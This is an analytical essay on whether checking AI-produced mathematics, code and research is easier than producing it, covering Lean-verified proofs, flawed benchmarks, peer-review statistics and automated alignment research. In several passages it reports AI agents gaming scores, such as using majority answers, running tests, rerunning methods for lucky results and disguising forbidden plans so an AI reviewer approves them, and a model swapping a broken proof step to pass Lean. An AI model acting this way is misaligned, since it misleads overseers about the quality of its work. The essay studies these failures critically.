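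Lean's proof checking has two loopholes, both easy to close. An author can write "sorry" as a placeholder for a missing step, and can also add new axioms. Adding the theorem itself as an axiom would give a valid one-line proof. Reviewers therefore use Lean to list the axioms a proof depends on. *The Positive Defect Problem* (2026), for example, has no missing steps and uses only the three standard axioms: propositional extensionality, choice and quotient soundness.

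A proof checker guarantees only the statement as written, which may not be the one its author intended. In Lean's natural numbers, subtracting a larger number from a smaller one gives 0, so 3 − 5 = 0. Someone who forgets this while formalising a claim about differences will prove a different claim. A theorem about every object with certain properties is automatically true if no such object exists. A proof that "every AI system meeting these conditions is safe" would be worthless if no real system met the conditions.

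*The Positive Defect Problem* shows how far a valid Lean library can be from its subject. The paper is about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how liquids and gases flow, and Lean has checked every implication in it. But the theorems are about sequences and functions of real numbers, and the fluid comes in only through assumptions, some of them from earlier literature. The paper states this openly, but a reader who saw only that the code compiled could easily miss it.

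### Two versions of one proof

One of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million each, asks whether a smooth three-dimensional flow governed by the Navier–Stokes equations always stays smooth. In *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), OpenAI announced a proof that it does not, in the version of the problem that allows an outside force to push the fluid. According to the company's account in Mint's *What is Navier-Stokes problem?*, about 10,000 AI agents found the solution in 88 hours, and writing it in Lean and checking it took another 17 hours.

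*Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) shows that OpenAI's Lean code does not confirm the 166-page written proof released with it. In one lemma, the written proof bounds a quantity using four extra derivatives of a function, while the Lean code needs five, which is a weaker result. In another place, both the bound and the argument for it are different.

They show how this can happen with a much simpler example. The polynomial $x^3 - x^2 - x + 1$ is never negative when $x \geq -1$. They gave GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, this claim with a bad proof, which factorised the polynomial as $(x-1)(x+1)^2$. At $x = 0$ the polynomial equals 1 and this expression equals −1, so the factorisation is wrong. When they asked for the argument in Lean, the model used the correct factorisation, $(x-1)^2(x+1)$, and Lean accepted the result. The Lean proof was valid, but the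 written proof was still wrong. If success is measured only by whether Lean accepts the code, a system does best by replacing any broken step it reaches.

Bastounis and colleagues do not claim that OpenAI's written proof contains an error. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, Hansen thinks the Lean code solves the problem, and OpenAI says its models may have found two distinct proofs. So the main theorem looks secure, but the 166-page paper still needs ordinary peer review. A mathematician who uses the paper's four-derivative bound elsewhere is relying on a result Lean never checked.

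Bastounis and colleagues also prove that resolving the ambiguities in ordinary mathematical writing is, in general, harder than the halting problem. Like Rice's theorem, this result doesn't rule out checking in practice, because a reviewer can still send back an ambiguous proof.

The way the researchers documented the mismatches supports Christiano's hopes for AI critics. They told GPT-6 Astra which lemma worried them, which made its search easier, and it described the discrepancy in under four minutes. They could then confirm the discrepancy by reading both versions, although they call this work delicate and very time-consuming.

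### Reading the top of the file

Even if nobody reads a machine-checked proof, somebody has to read the statement it proves. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a 17-million-line Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about how the prime numbers are distributed. He had found the proof with Anthropic's model Claude. Hindustan Times' *Prime-number puzzle & fluid equations* reports that a day later the organisation that develops Lean and the one that supports its shared library certified that both the statement and the proof were correct. A later Hindustan Times article, *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems*, says that nobody outside the team had yet reported confirming the statement. The certificate quoted in the earlier article explicitly covers the statement, so the later article is probably mistaken.

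This is close to the best case an optimist could cite. No person has read the whole proof, and Alpöge admits he does not fully understand it, but James Maynard, a mathematician at Oxford, was 98 or 99% certain it was correct.

A second case took longer to check. In October OpenAI announced a proof that Yang–Mills theory, which physicists use to describe three of the four fundamental forces, is mathematically sound. According to Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy*, five outside physicists checked that about a million lines of Lean corresponded to the problem. Fifteen days after OpenAI's announcement, they said they were satisfied, but they did not claim to fully understand the 1,147-page written proof.

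Alpöge's proof is 17 times as long as the Yang–Mills code, but its certificate took one day and the Yang–Mills certificate took 15. The comparison is rough, because the committee had other matters to settle too. One likely reason for the difference is that the Riemann hypothesis takes only a few lines to state, since Lean's library already defines the zeta function. A statement about Yang–Mills theory needs many more definitions, and a mistake in any of them would change the theorem. If this is right, the work left to people depends on how complicated the question is and hardly at all on how long or clever the answer is, which is what supervising a more capable system requires.

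Formal checking works only if someone can write the question in formal terms. Nobody has a formal definition of "this system will not deceive its users", and anyone who tried to write one would face the same difficulty as Wentworth's fridge buyer.

### Hundreds of results at once

Most mathematical work comes without a complete formal proof. In *Our First Proof submissions* (February 2026), OpenAI published its attempts at ten research-level problems and noted that correctness is hard to establish without expert review. On 6 October it published 722 manuscripts, all by an unreleased model. They covered 372 of the roughly 4,000 problems the company had given the model, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*.

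*On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI claimed full solutions to 63% of the 372 problems and solutions of special cases for another 27%. Complete Lean proofs accompanied 42%. Four days after the release, nobody had confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. Only 78 of the results were counterexamples, which are often the easiest to check because one object is enough to disprove a claim.

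OpenAI withdrew three mathematics manuscripts a day after publishing them because a sign error had invalidated an argument in one and a construction that the other two relied on. It also revised 14 more, as Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reports. Accounts differ on who found the sign error. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) credits outside experts, while Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* reports that OpenAI found it in an internal audit. An outside discovery would be better evidence that readers can catch such mistakes.

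Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the results to be right or fixable, but he also expects errors, possibly serious ones, among those without a Lean proof. Finding them means reading manuscripts that many experts find hard to read. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University called some of them AI slop. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician says a senior colleague found the solution to one of his favourite problems unintelligible. She also asked GPT-5.6 Sol, another OpenAI model, about the release, and it called at least one of the high-profile results a serious hallucination, which gives a judge nothing specific to confirm.

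A proof checker also does not test whether a result matters. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London looked at 30 manuscripts in his speciality, number theory, and thought seven were relevant. One of the 30 had a Lean proof. Lean does not detect borrowed ideas either. OpenAI had published ten earlier results in August, each with a Lean proof, and experts told Scientific American that two of the most exciting ones used recent ideas from other mathematicians without properly citing them.

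People can verify a proof without understanding it. In NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026), mathematicians who believe the Navier–Stokes proof is correct say they have learned very little from it. Frank Calegari, a number theorist at the University of Chicago, wrote after the Riemann announcement that a proof and an understanding of it are now "quite different things". This is a minor loss for someone who only needs to know that a theorem is true. It would be a larger loss in alignment, because a certificate doesn't help people decide whether a theorem's assumptions still hold for the next system.

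### Answer keys with mistakes in them

Most AI training and testing in mathematics uses a simpler check than Lean. A program compares the model's final answer with a reference answer. The comparison is almost never wrong, but the reference answer can be incorrect.

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, maintains FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard problems written by expert mathematicians. In June 2026 it released a corrected version that addressed errors in 42% of the problems. Some of these errors may not have changed an answer, since a problem can also be ambiguous. The original problems contained these errors even though the mathematicians had plenty of time and chose their own questions.

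Errors in reference answers do more harm in training than in testing. If 10% of the answers are wrong, a perfect model scores 90% on the test, which is inconvenient but harmless. Training on the same answers rewards the model for reproducing the author's mistakes and penalises it for being right on those questions.

### What passing the tests shows

Programmers usually check code by running it on chosen inputs and comparing the results with the expected ones. Even a function that takes just two 32-bit numbers has about $1.8 \times 10^{19}$ possible inputs, and a computer trying a billion of them a second would need more than 580 years to try them all. So tests usually cover only a sample of inputs, and somebody has to choose that sample and decide what the right results are. Tests can therefore reject correct code or accept incorrect code.

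SWE-bench Verified is a benchmark of 500 real problems from open-source software projects. A model has to change the project's code so that hidden tests pass. The benchmark is called "Verified" because OpenAI hired developers in 2024 to screen out unfair problems. In February 2026 OpenAI audited 138 problems that models often failed and found that at least 59.4% of them, or about 82, had tests that rejected correct solutions. The rate in the whole benchmark is lower, because the audit covered the most suspicious cases, but it is at least 16%. OpenAI also found that some of the problems had appeared in the training data of leading models, and it no longer considers the benchmark a good measure of coding ability.

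METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, has studied the opposite error. In March 2026 it reported that maintainers of some of the same open-source projects would reject roughly half of the AI-written changes that had passed the benchmark's tests. This estimate adjusts for the fact that maintainers also reject some human-written changes that their projects had accepted. In a smaller comparison from 2025, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's code passed the tests on 38% of 18 real programming tasks, but none of it was ready to use as it stood.

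These results are about agents from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may do better. The agents also had no chance to respond to a reviewer's comments, as a human programmer would. METR did not call the shortfall a basic limit on what the models can do. Whatever the model, though, hidden tests mostly measure whether code runs correctly, while maintainers also care whether it fits the rest of the project, whether the next person will understand it, and whether it comes with adequate tests and documentation of its own. Code can therefore pass the hidden tests and still fall short of maintainers' standards without any cheating, although deliberate cheating on tests makes the problem worse.

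Programmers can go beyond tests with formal verification, which works very well where it applies. In 2011 researchers at the University of Utah tested compilers, the programs that translate code into a form a computer can run, on randomly generated inputs and found more than 300 bugs. In CompCert, a compiler with a machine-checked proof of its core, the only errors they found were in parts the proof did not cover. But compilers suit formal verification unusually well because it is easy to say what they should do. The translated program must behave like the original. The customer in Wentworth's app example has no specification that simple.

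### When producing costs almost nothing

So far "easier" has mostly meant that a weaker judge can do the checking, or that the checking is reliable. But checking can cost more than generating. OpenAI's ten August results took about $2,000 worth of tokens to find, according to its *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*. Leech and colleagues very roughly estimate that each October result cost between $100 and $1,000.

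If a specialist needs two weeks, or 80 hours, to check one result without a Lean proof, and their time costs $100 an hour, each check costs $8,000, which is 8 to 80 times as much as producing the result. About 216 of the October results (58%) lack a complete Lean proof, and at that rate one specialist would need almost nine years to check them. The specialist may still find it far easier to check a result than to discover it, but that compares checking with human discovery, and the results now come from a machine.

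The same happens in software. Suppose a team can spend 50 hours a week on review, at an hour per change, and that 2% of changes contain a serious flaw, which a full review catches 80% of the time. When programmers write 50 changes a week, on average one is flawed and 0.2 flawed changes get through. If AI agents raise the number to 500 and the team still reviews 50, then on average 10 are flawed, the team catches 0.8, and 9.2 get through. The team ships ten times as many changes and 46 times as many flaws, even though the share of flawed changes and the share of flaws a full review catches are the same as before. The team could instead review all 500 changes for six minutes each, but those reviews would presumably catch less.

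In *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (February 2026), Christian Catalini, Xiang Hui and Jane Wu model an economy in which the cost of automating a task falls exponentially, while the cost of verifying the result depends on human time and experience, which barely improve. The gap between what AI agents can do and what people can afford to check therefore keeps growing. Firms still have a reason to use unchecked work, because they get the savings and other people bear part of the harm. In the model, the supply of people who can judge the work also shrinks, because AI does the work that used to train junior workers, and experts help to train the systems that replace them.

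The conclusion depends heavily on the assumption that verification will stay slow and be done by people, and mathematics is the clearest counterexample. The agents that found OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof also formalised it in 17 hours, and specialists certified 17 million lines of Lean in a day. Where a checker exists, the effort of checking falls along with the effort of producing. AI critics could have a similar effect on code, to the extent that people can trust them. Firms would also have less incentive to deploy unchecked work if they were liable for the damage it caused.

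Not everything needs checking. If 372 theorems are independent, an error in one doesn't affect the others, and a reader can check a random sample to estimate how many of the rest are wrong. Sampling works less well for software, since one backdoor can compromise the whole program. The three withdrawn manuscripts fall between these cases, because two of them relied on the mistake in the third.

The model fits better where the remaining check is a judgement that nobody has formalised, such as whether a maintainer would want a change in the project or whether a theorem was worth proving. In those cases, the same few people have more to judge as output grows.

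Judges can also shift some of the work of checking back to the producer. Alex Townsend, a mathematician at Cornell, told Retraction Watch that OpenAI should have released the manuscripts with Lean proofs first. A journal could refuse AI-written proofs that come without a Lean version. It would lose some correct results, at least until the model could formalise them, and a good deal of mathematics is still awkward to write in Lean, but a computer would do the extra work. A software project can likewise require small changes with thorough tests, which makes review quicker, though a maintainer still has to read them.

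## Judging research and research agendas

Most research comes without a proof checker or tests, so people have to judge it by reading. Sometimes they want to know whether a result is correct, for example whether a training method made a model more honest. Sometimes they want to know whether a paper is good, which also depends on whether the result is new, clearly explained and worth knowing. And sometimes they have to decide whether a research agenda, which may run to dozens of papers, deserves years of effort. Someone who can answer one of these questions reliably can't necessarily answer the others.

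### Predicting which results will hold up

Researchers can check an experimental result by repeating the experiment, which also tests people's predictions about whether the result will hold up. Camerer, Dreber and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating the replicability of social science experiments in Nature and Science*, repeated 21 published experiments with much larger samples, and 13 of the results held up. Before the repeats, other researchers had traded bets on whether each result would hold up. If a price above 50% counts as a prediction of success, the market predicted 18 of the 21 outcomes correctly. Always predicting success would have been correct for 13. Gordon and colleagues (2021), in *Predicting replicability*, pooled 103 results from four projects like this one and found that the markets were right 73% of the time.

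People outside the field can also predict, to some extent, which studies will replicate. Hoogeveen and colleagues (2020), in *Laypeople Can Predict Which Social-Science Studies Will Be Replicated Successfully*, gave short descriptions of 27 studies to people without a doctorate in psychology. Their predictions were right 59% of the time with the descriptions alone and 67% of the time when they were also told how strong the original evidence was.

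These forecasts support the optimists, because reading about a study takes far less time than repeating it, and people who could not have run the experiments still did slightly better than guessing. But unreliable results in social science often have visible signs, such as a small sample or a claim that seems too surprising, and an AI system trained on human approval might learn to avoid these signs. A successful repeat also shows only that an effect occurs again, and the authors' explanation of it may still be wrong.

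### Two committees, the same papers

There is no such test of whether a paper is good, so researchers have mostly measured whether judges agree. NeurIPS, the machine learning conference that Leike cites, has done this twice by sending about a tenth of its submissions to two separate committees. Cortes and Lawrence ran the first experiment as the conference's chairs in 2014 and revisit it in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (2021). The committees disagreed about whether to accept 43 of 166 papers, or 26%. *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023) describes the larger 2021 experiment, in which the committees disagreed about 203 of 882 papers, or 23%.

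In *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach*, Leike cites a 77% agreement rate in peer review, which he thinks is high. He estimates that a paper takes more than 1,000 hours to write, while four three-hour reviews take 12 hours in total.

However, two committees that never read the papers would often agree too, because both would reject most of them. If each committee accepts a share $a$ of the papers at random, they agree with probability

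$$a^2 + (1-a)^2$$

Two committees choosing papers at random would agree on 62.5% of them at an acceptance rate of 25%, about the rate in 2014, and on 64.9% at 22.7%, the average rate in 2021. Reading the papers raised agreement to 77% in 2021, about a third of the way from chance to perfect agreement, and the 2014 committees did almost as well.

Raw agreement is a poor measure of judgement when most of the verdicts are the same. A reviewer who rejected all 882 papers without opening them would have agreed with one committee on 76.6% of the papers and with the other on 77.9%, about as often as the committees agreed with each other.

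Leike compares the 77% favourably with the rate at which people who label outputs for OpenAI agree with one another, which is 70 to 80%. If the labellers are choosing between two outputs, they would agree 50% of the time by guessing, so their agreement is 40 to 60% of the way from chance to perfect. By this measure, the labellers agree more than the reviewers do.

Beygelzimer and colleagues also report that one committee rejected about half (50.6%) of the papers the other accepted. This figure describes the same decisions as the 77% agreement, though it sounds much worse. The committees both rejected 580 papers, both accepted 99 and split on 203, so they mostly agreed on rejections. One committee accepted 206 papers, and the other accepted only 99 of those. If both had chosen at random, they would have had about 46 in common.

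The 580 joint rejections include 118 papers that authors withdrew after seeing their reviews. Each withdrawal removed the paper from both committees and so counted as agreement. Without these papers, the committees agreed 73% of the time.

These results don't measure how often a committee is right, but a simple model gives a rough estimate. Suppose that 22.7% of the papers deserve a place, that the two committees are equally good at spotting them, and that they make their mistakes independently. The 2021 results then imply that each committee accepts about 68% of the deserving papers and 9% of the others. About two thirds of the accepted papers deserve their place, even though a second committee would reject half of them. Such a committee is a useful filter, but much less so when good papers are rare. If only 1% of an AI system's papers deserved a place, about 7% of those the committee accepted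 would.

### Weak papers are easier to recognise than strong ones

Committees agree less with each other as they become more selective. Beygelzimer and colleagues calculated the effect of moving the conference's threshold, using the committees' notes on which papers they would have moved up or down.

| Share of papers accepted | Accepted papers that the other committee would reject | The same, if both chose at random |
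|---|---|---|
| 34.4% | 42.7% | 65.6% |
| 22.7% | 50.6% | 77.3% |
| 16.0% | 63.2% | 84.0% |
| 3.1% | 88.8% | 96.9% |

The last row covers the papers that committees picked for a talk or a "spotlight". Leike writes that committees agreed on these 94% of the time, but this doesn't show that experts can reliably recognise the best work. One committee picked 29 papers and the other 25, and they had three in common. They agreed 94% of the time or slightly more because both left out nearly all the papers, and two committees picking that many at random would also have agreed about 94% of the time.

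The two committees picked 54 favourites between them, and in 26 cases (48%) the other committee rejected the paper outright, which is close to the 51% rate for ordinary accepted papers. With only 54 cases the difference could easily be chance, but there is no sign that any competent committee would accept a paper that one committee loved.

Some of the disagreement was over papers that could have gone either way. If near misses count as agreement, the committees disagreed about 16% of the papers instead of 23%. The organisers asked the people who had overseen the disputed papers what had happened. In 48% of the answers they said that the paper was borderline, in 45% they stood by their own committee's decision, and in only 7% they thought the other committee had been right.

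In other cases one committee had found a serious problem that the other had missed, such as an incorrect proof, a flawed method or earlier work that had done the same thing. The conference rejected four papers that one committee had accepted, because the organisers considered them fatally flawed. So committees sometimes disagree about a paper's quality because one of them has failed to notice that it is wrong. If only one committee had reviewed these papers, it might have been the one that missed the flaw.

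Authors don't judge their own papers much better. In a survey alongside the 2021 experiment, the typical author gave their paper a 70% chance of acceptance, but about a quarter of papers were accepted. Co-authors who had written several papers together disagreed about which was better roughly a third of the time.

To find out where the disagreement comes from, Cortes and Lawrence fitted a model to about 6,000 scores from 2014. It split each score into a part shared by the paper's reviewers, the reviewer's general harshness, and an opinion peculiar to that reviewer. After removing harshness, they found that the shared and peculiar parts were almost exactly equal. In simulations, committees with three such reviewers per paper confirmed about 62% of each other's acceptances. Adding reviewers increased agreement, but each one helped less than the last.

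More agreement would not necessarily mean better decisions. Cortes and Lawrence point out that two committees could agree perfectly by accepting the papers with the most references. They add that if committees are bound to make mistakes, it may be better for the mistakes to differ, because then no kind of paper is wrongly rejected every time. The same applies to training on human judgements, because it averages out individual mistakes but not shared ones.

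To get some evidence on whether the reviewers had judged the 2014 submissions correctly, Cortes and Lawrence counted the papers' citations seven years later. Among the 414 accepted papers, reviewers' scores had no measurable correlation with citations (0.05). Among the 680 rejected papers they could trace, the correlation was weak (0.22). The most cited rejected paper had more citations than all but two of the accepted ones. They conclude that the process was good at identifying poor papers but bad at identifying good ones.

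This is weaker evidence than it sounds. Citations are a rough measure of quality, and accepted papers all have fairly high scores, so any correlation among them will look small. But if the conclusion is right, it partly suits Leike's plan, which can work if some good research is rejected, but not if bad research is accepted. Reviewers seem better at recognising weak work than good work, though the papers with fatal flaws show that they don't do it reliably.

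### When AI agents write the papers

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) looked for judges who would be hard to fool. They took the central question of each of two unpublished papers that human researchers had submitted to NeurIPS and gave each question to an AI agent running Claude Opus 4.8. One question was how to control the characters a language model takes on, and the other was how to detect when data in a table no longer resemble a model's training data. Each agent had six days, including an extension, $3,000 to spend on running the model, and computers for experiments. Researchers who had written the original papers then graded the agents' papers as they would grade conference submissions.

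The reviewers rejected both papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had done all the engineering without help, apart from a software bug that the researchers fixed, and the reviewers liked the agents' early ideas and literature surveys. But the experiments were small and badly chosen, and the conclusions went far beyond the results. One agent tried a few signals from inside a model, found that they didn't work, and concluded that no such signal would work.

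These judges had spent months on the same questions, so they knew far more about them than an ordinary reviewer would. They also knew that an AI system had written the papers, might have favored their own solutions, and are co-authors of the study. Kirgis and colleagues disclose that some of the team are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself explosively. Still, a second run on one of the questions, with GPT-5.6 Sol, produced many of the same failures. Two papers are a very small sample, and the result applies to models from the first half of 2026.

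The agents also had AI reviewers. One was a separate agent that saw only the finished paper and a conference review form. Across 15 rounds of revision, it never recommended acceptance, and it raised many of the complaints that the human experts later made. For example, it called one agent's test cases "hand-picked". But it listed the serious problems alongside many minor ones and usually gave a "weak reject", while the experts thought the papers were nowhere near acceptable. The agents mostly responded to its criticism by adding caveats and claiming less. They also gave too much weight to an outside reviewing tool that had recommended accepting early drafts.

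Kirgis and colleagues see signs here of a gap between generating and verifying research. If AI reviewers can recognise poor work that AI researchers can't yet avoid producing, developers could use the reviewers' verdicts to train better researchers. But the study can't show that the reviewers recognised poor work. Both papers were bad, so a reviewer that rejects everything would have had the same record, and it would also have matched the NeurIPS committees. A better test would include good papers, to see whether the AI reviewers accept them.

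Anonymous peer review, the usual alternative, is easy to exploit when papers are quick to produce. In the 2021 experiment, a paper that one committee rejected had about a 15% chance of acceptance by the other. If a developer submitted ten AI-written papers with this chance, at least one would get in about 80% of the time. The developer could then announce the acceptance without mentioning the rejections. Very bad papers presumably have a smaller chance, but a developer can also submit more than ten.

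### When a score does the judging

AI agents have done much better on questions where a computer can grade the answer. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu, Leike and colleagues had agents work on weak-to-strong generalisation, in which a weaker model teaches a stronger one. The score was the share of the performance gap between the two models that a training method closed.

According to Anthropic, two of its researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods and closed 23% of the gap between two small models. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then closed 97% after five more days, working a combined 800 hours at a cost of about $18,000. A server computed the scores, so no person had to judge whether an idea was promising or an argument convincing. But people had set the measure, and Anthropic had deliberately chosen a problem with a single objective measure.

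Even so, people had to look at how the agents got their scores. One agent found that the most common answer to a maths question was usually right, so it ignored the teacher and had the strong model pick that answer. Another, which was supposed to predict whether a program worked, ran the program against some tests and read off the result. Anthropic detected and disqualified these entries.

The score also didn't measure how much the discovery was worth. On problems the agents had not worked on, the best method closed 94% of the gap in maths and 47% in coding. The second-best method did well on maths but made coding worse. When Anthropic tried the best method on Claude Sonnet 4 with its normal training system, it found no statistically significant improvement. Anthropic thinks this may be a limitation of an early trial that tested a single idea. It also says that the agents tend to exploit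 features of the particular models and data they are given. So the 97% is a correct result about two small models, and judging it as alignment research requires knowing how well the method works on other models and data.

Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, addressed this by using several measures. Their agents, running Claude Opus 4.8, tried to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour in small models, including deception, flattery and giving in to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get round a model's safety training. For each kind, people had selected three to five public benchmarks. The score on a benchmark was the share of the possible improvement that a method achieved:

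$$\text{closed} = \frac{\text{score} - \text{baseline}}{\text{optimum} - \text{baseline}}$$

The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of the shares of the gap closed on each benchmark, which is zero if any share is zero. A method that closes 60% of the gap on two benchmarks and none of it on a third has an ordinary average of 40% but a geometric mean of 0, so an agent can't succeed by concentrating on the easy benchmarks. A method also failed if it made the model significantly worse at general knowledge, maths or following instructions.

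The agents never saw the benchmarks' test questions. The researchers also tested the methods on a benchmark they had never mentioned to the agents, and the top method improved scores on it for all ten behaviours. The best methods also helped in almost every comparison using Petri, a tool in which an AI system holds conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour. The gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times as large. But when the agents worked towards only one benchmark, their methods did not generalise. How well an automatic score measures research quality therefore depends a great deal on what people choose to include in it.

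Almost all the day-to-day judging was automatic. The agents produced 1,601 methods, and reviewing each for 12 hours would have taken one person almost ten years. Instead, another copy of Claude Opus 4.8 read each method's code before it ran, to check that it followed the rules and matched its written description. Afterwards, AI monitors checked the agents' records and flagged 39 methods, or 2.4%, for cheating. In 26 of these cases, the agent had rerun the same method to get a better score through random variation. Other agents had disguised a forbidden plan so that the AI reviewer would approve it.

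The 2.4% includes only the cheating that the monitors caught. The monitor that confirmed each case was the same model as the agents, so it may have had the same blind spots. Chen and colleagues also say that their agents were not trying hard to avoid detection, and that a system more eager for reward might try harder. No method they report as the best for any behaviour involved a confirmed attempt at cheating.

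For comparison, 28 people with experience in AI safety research had up to eight hours each to propose a method. The agents' best method beat the best human proposal on all seven behaviours the people covered, after 6.4 hours on average. Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a fair contest, because the people submitted one idea and never saw how it scored, while the agents could keep trying. The agents' figure is also the best of roughly 150 attempts, so part of it is luck. If random variation in the scores had a standard deviation of about 3 points, the best of 150 equally good methods would look about 8 points better than it was.

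In a smaller experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 improved an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8. In about 60 hours, it raised the model's score on a Petri audit to 65%, compared with 72% for the version that Anthropic released after its full alignment training. This is the closest thing in the study to a weaker system aligning a stronger one. But Sonnet 5 was working directly to raise the Petri score, which the main experiments had used as an independent test. Chen and colleagues also didn't check whether the improvement would survive further training on other tasks.

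### Whether an agenda is worth years of work

Research funders have to judge work that nobody has done yet. In *Low agreement among reviewers evaluating the same NIH grant applications*, Pier and colleagues (2018) recreated the US National Institutes of Health's review process with 43 reviewers and 25 applications. Two reviewers' scores for the same application were no more alike than their scores for different applications, and an application's outcome seemed to depend more on who reviewed it than on what it proposed.

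All 25 applications had eventually won funding, so the reviewers were comparing good proposals with other good proposals. They might well have agreed about hopeless ones if any had been included. Their disagreement fits the NeurIPS experiments, in which the committees agreed least about the best papers. It also suggests that a panel of experts would have trouble picking the most promising of several respectable agendas, which is roughly what a laboratory has to do when it decides what its automated researchers should work on.

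People find it hard to predict the impact of research even when the work is finished. In 2014 NeurIPS reviewers also marked whether each paper might have a major impact. These marks correlated at only 0.27 between the two committees, compared with 0.55 for the overall scores. Among accepted papers, they correlated at 0.16 with later citations. The best predictor of citations was reviewers' confidence in their own reviews (0.25), perhaps because reviewers were more confident about clearly written papers.

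Leike concedes much of this for alignment. On conceptual questions, he writes, the best sign of progress is whether other researchers think there has been any, and they largely disagree. He again suggests choosing problems where a number shows whether each change is an improvement, so that people who disagree about the direction can at least confirm that the number went up.

A measurable score makes the daily work of research easier to judge, but people still have to choose what to measure. Anthropic's agents could improve their weak-to-strong score without considering whether a small model teaching a slightly larger one resembles people supervising a superhuman system. The people who set the task had to judge that, and the server that scored the work couldn't check their judgement. In *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think*, Bowkis and colleagues include steering a body of research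 among the tasks on which human judgement is systematically flawed.

Chen and colleagues tested whether human guidance on direction helps. Using the same behaviours and models, they started 30 runs from an experienced researcher's idea and let the agents in another 30 choose their own. The two groups did about equally well. This suggests that agents don't need people to choose their starting point if every idea gets a score within an hour or so, because they can soon drop a bad one. It is much weaker evidence about agendas that nobody can score for years, where a poor choice at the start might waste most of the effort before anyone notices.

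The two agents studied by Kirgis and colleagues show what can happen without a score. They began with their most ambitious ideas, tested them on small or artificial data, and gave them up after weak results. One agent had planned to spend 36 to 48 hours comparing three approaches, but it dropped two of them after about five hours, when it had some encouraging results from the third. Neither agent fundamentally changed direction after that, even though their AI reviewers kept rejecting the drafts and both finished with more than half of their model budget unspent. A researcher with better judgement might have questioned whether the early tests were good enough to justify those decisions.

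An automated researcher has no score to work towards for a behaviour that nobody has thought to measure. Chen and colleagues are concerned about failures that are too new or rare to have a benchmark but could become dangerous in more capable models, and about failures that appear only when a system works for days at a time. Their own experiments took about half an hour of training, which is why the agents could try so many ideas. If alignment problems take days to observe while improvements in capability show up quickly, alignment research could fall behind even with agents doing most of it.

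One of their suggestions is to train a model to predict which failures the next generation of AI systems will have, using what researchers knew about each past generation and what then went wrong. Researchers could eventually check these forecasts against what happened, as they can with the bets on replications. But there have been only a few generations of capable models, and a forecaster trained on them would have seen few or no examples of the kinds of failure that appear only in systems more capable than people.

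## Judging strategy and long-horizon plans

Research agendas and other plans are hard to judge for similar reasons. A company's strategy, a military campaign and an AI system's proposal for making its successor safe all need approval before anyone has seen the results, which take months or years to arrive for a *long-horizon* plan. A board can read a strategy in an afternoon that took its managers a year to develop, but it may not be able to tell a good strategy from a bad one, especially if the strategist is an AI system more capable than the board.

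### A finished game and a single move

Chess spectators find it easier to see who won than to judge whether a move in the middle of the game was good, because a move is only as good as the position it leads to against the opponent's best replies, and they have to work out what those replies are.

Suppose that each player always has about 30 legal moves, and a producer claims that a certain move forces a win within five rounds, where a round is the opponent's reply and the producer's answer. An exhaustive search for the win would cover $30^{10}$ sequences of moves, or about 600 trillion. If the producer supplies a complete strategy, with an answer to every reply, the judge only has to follow the opponent's choices, which leaves $30^5$ sequences, or about 24 million. Finding the win then takes about 24 million times as much work as judging the strategy, but judging it is still far too much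 work for a person. If the claim covers ten rounds, the judge faces as many sequences as the exhaustive search did for five. The strategy is a witness, but a very long one, which is why theorists place questions about forced wins in PSPACE and doubt that they have short witnesses.

The saving can also be much smaller than this, because chess programs skip lines of play that a sensible opponent would never allow. A program that always tried the strongest move first would examine only about 49 million sequences, twice as many as the judge would.

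In a chess position with 30 legal moves, verifying that a move is the best is harder than verifying that it wins, because it also requires comparing the move with the other 29. Listing the legal moves takes no skill, so anyone who could reliably judge every position could play perfect chess by judging the position after each move and choosing the best. Finding the best move therefore takes at most about 30 times as much work as judging one position. The same reasoning applies to any decision with a short list of options. A government deciding whether to build a railway has two options, and nearly all the work is in judging them.

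When there are many options, thinking of the right one is a large part of the work, and chess gives the optimists some support. *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (Kahneman and Klein, 2009) describes Adriaan de Groot's finding that mediocre players often did not even consider the best moves, while grandmasters quickly identified the most promising ones. It also says that Bobby Fischer and Garry Kasparov saw patterns that other grandmasters missed, but that the others could recognise the idea as sound once someone led them through it. Those grandmasters were among the best players in the world, though, and nobody was trying to trick them.

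### What makes a plan harder than a chess move

Both chess players can see the whole board, and the rules never change. Plans for the real world have uncertain consequences, so the value of a plan is an average over everything that might happen, weighted by how likely it is:

$$V(\text{plan}) = \sum_{s} P(s \mid \text{plan}) \, U(s)$$

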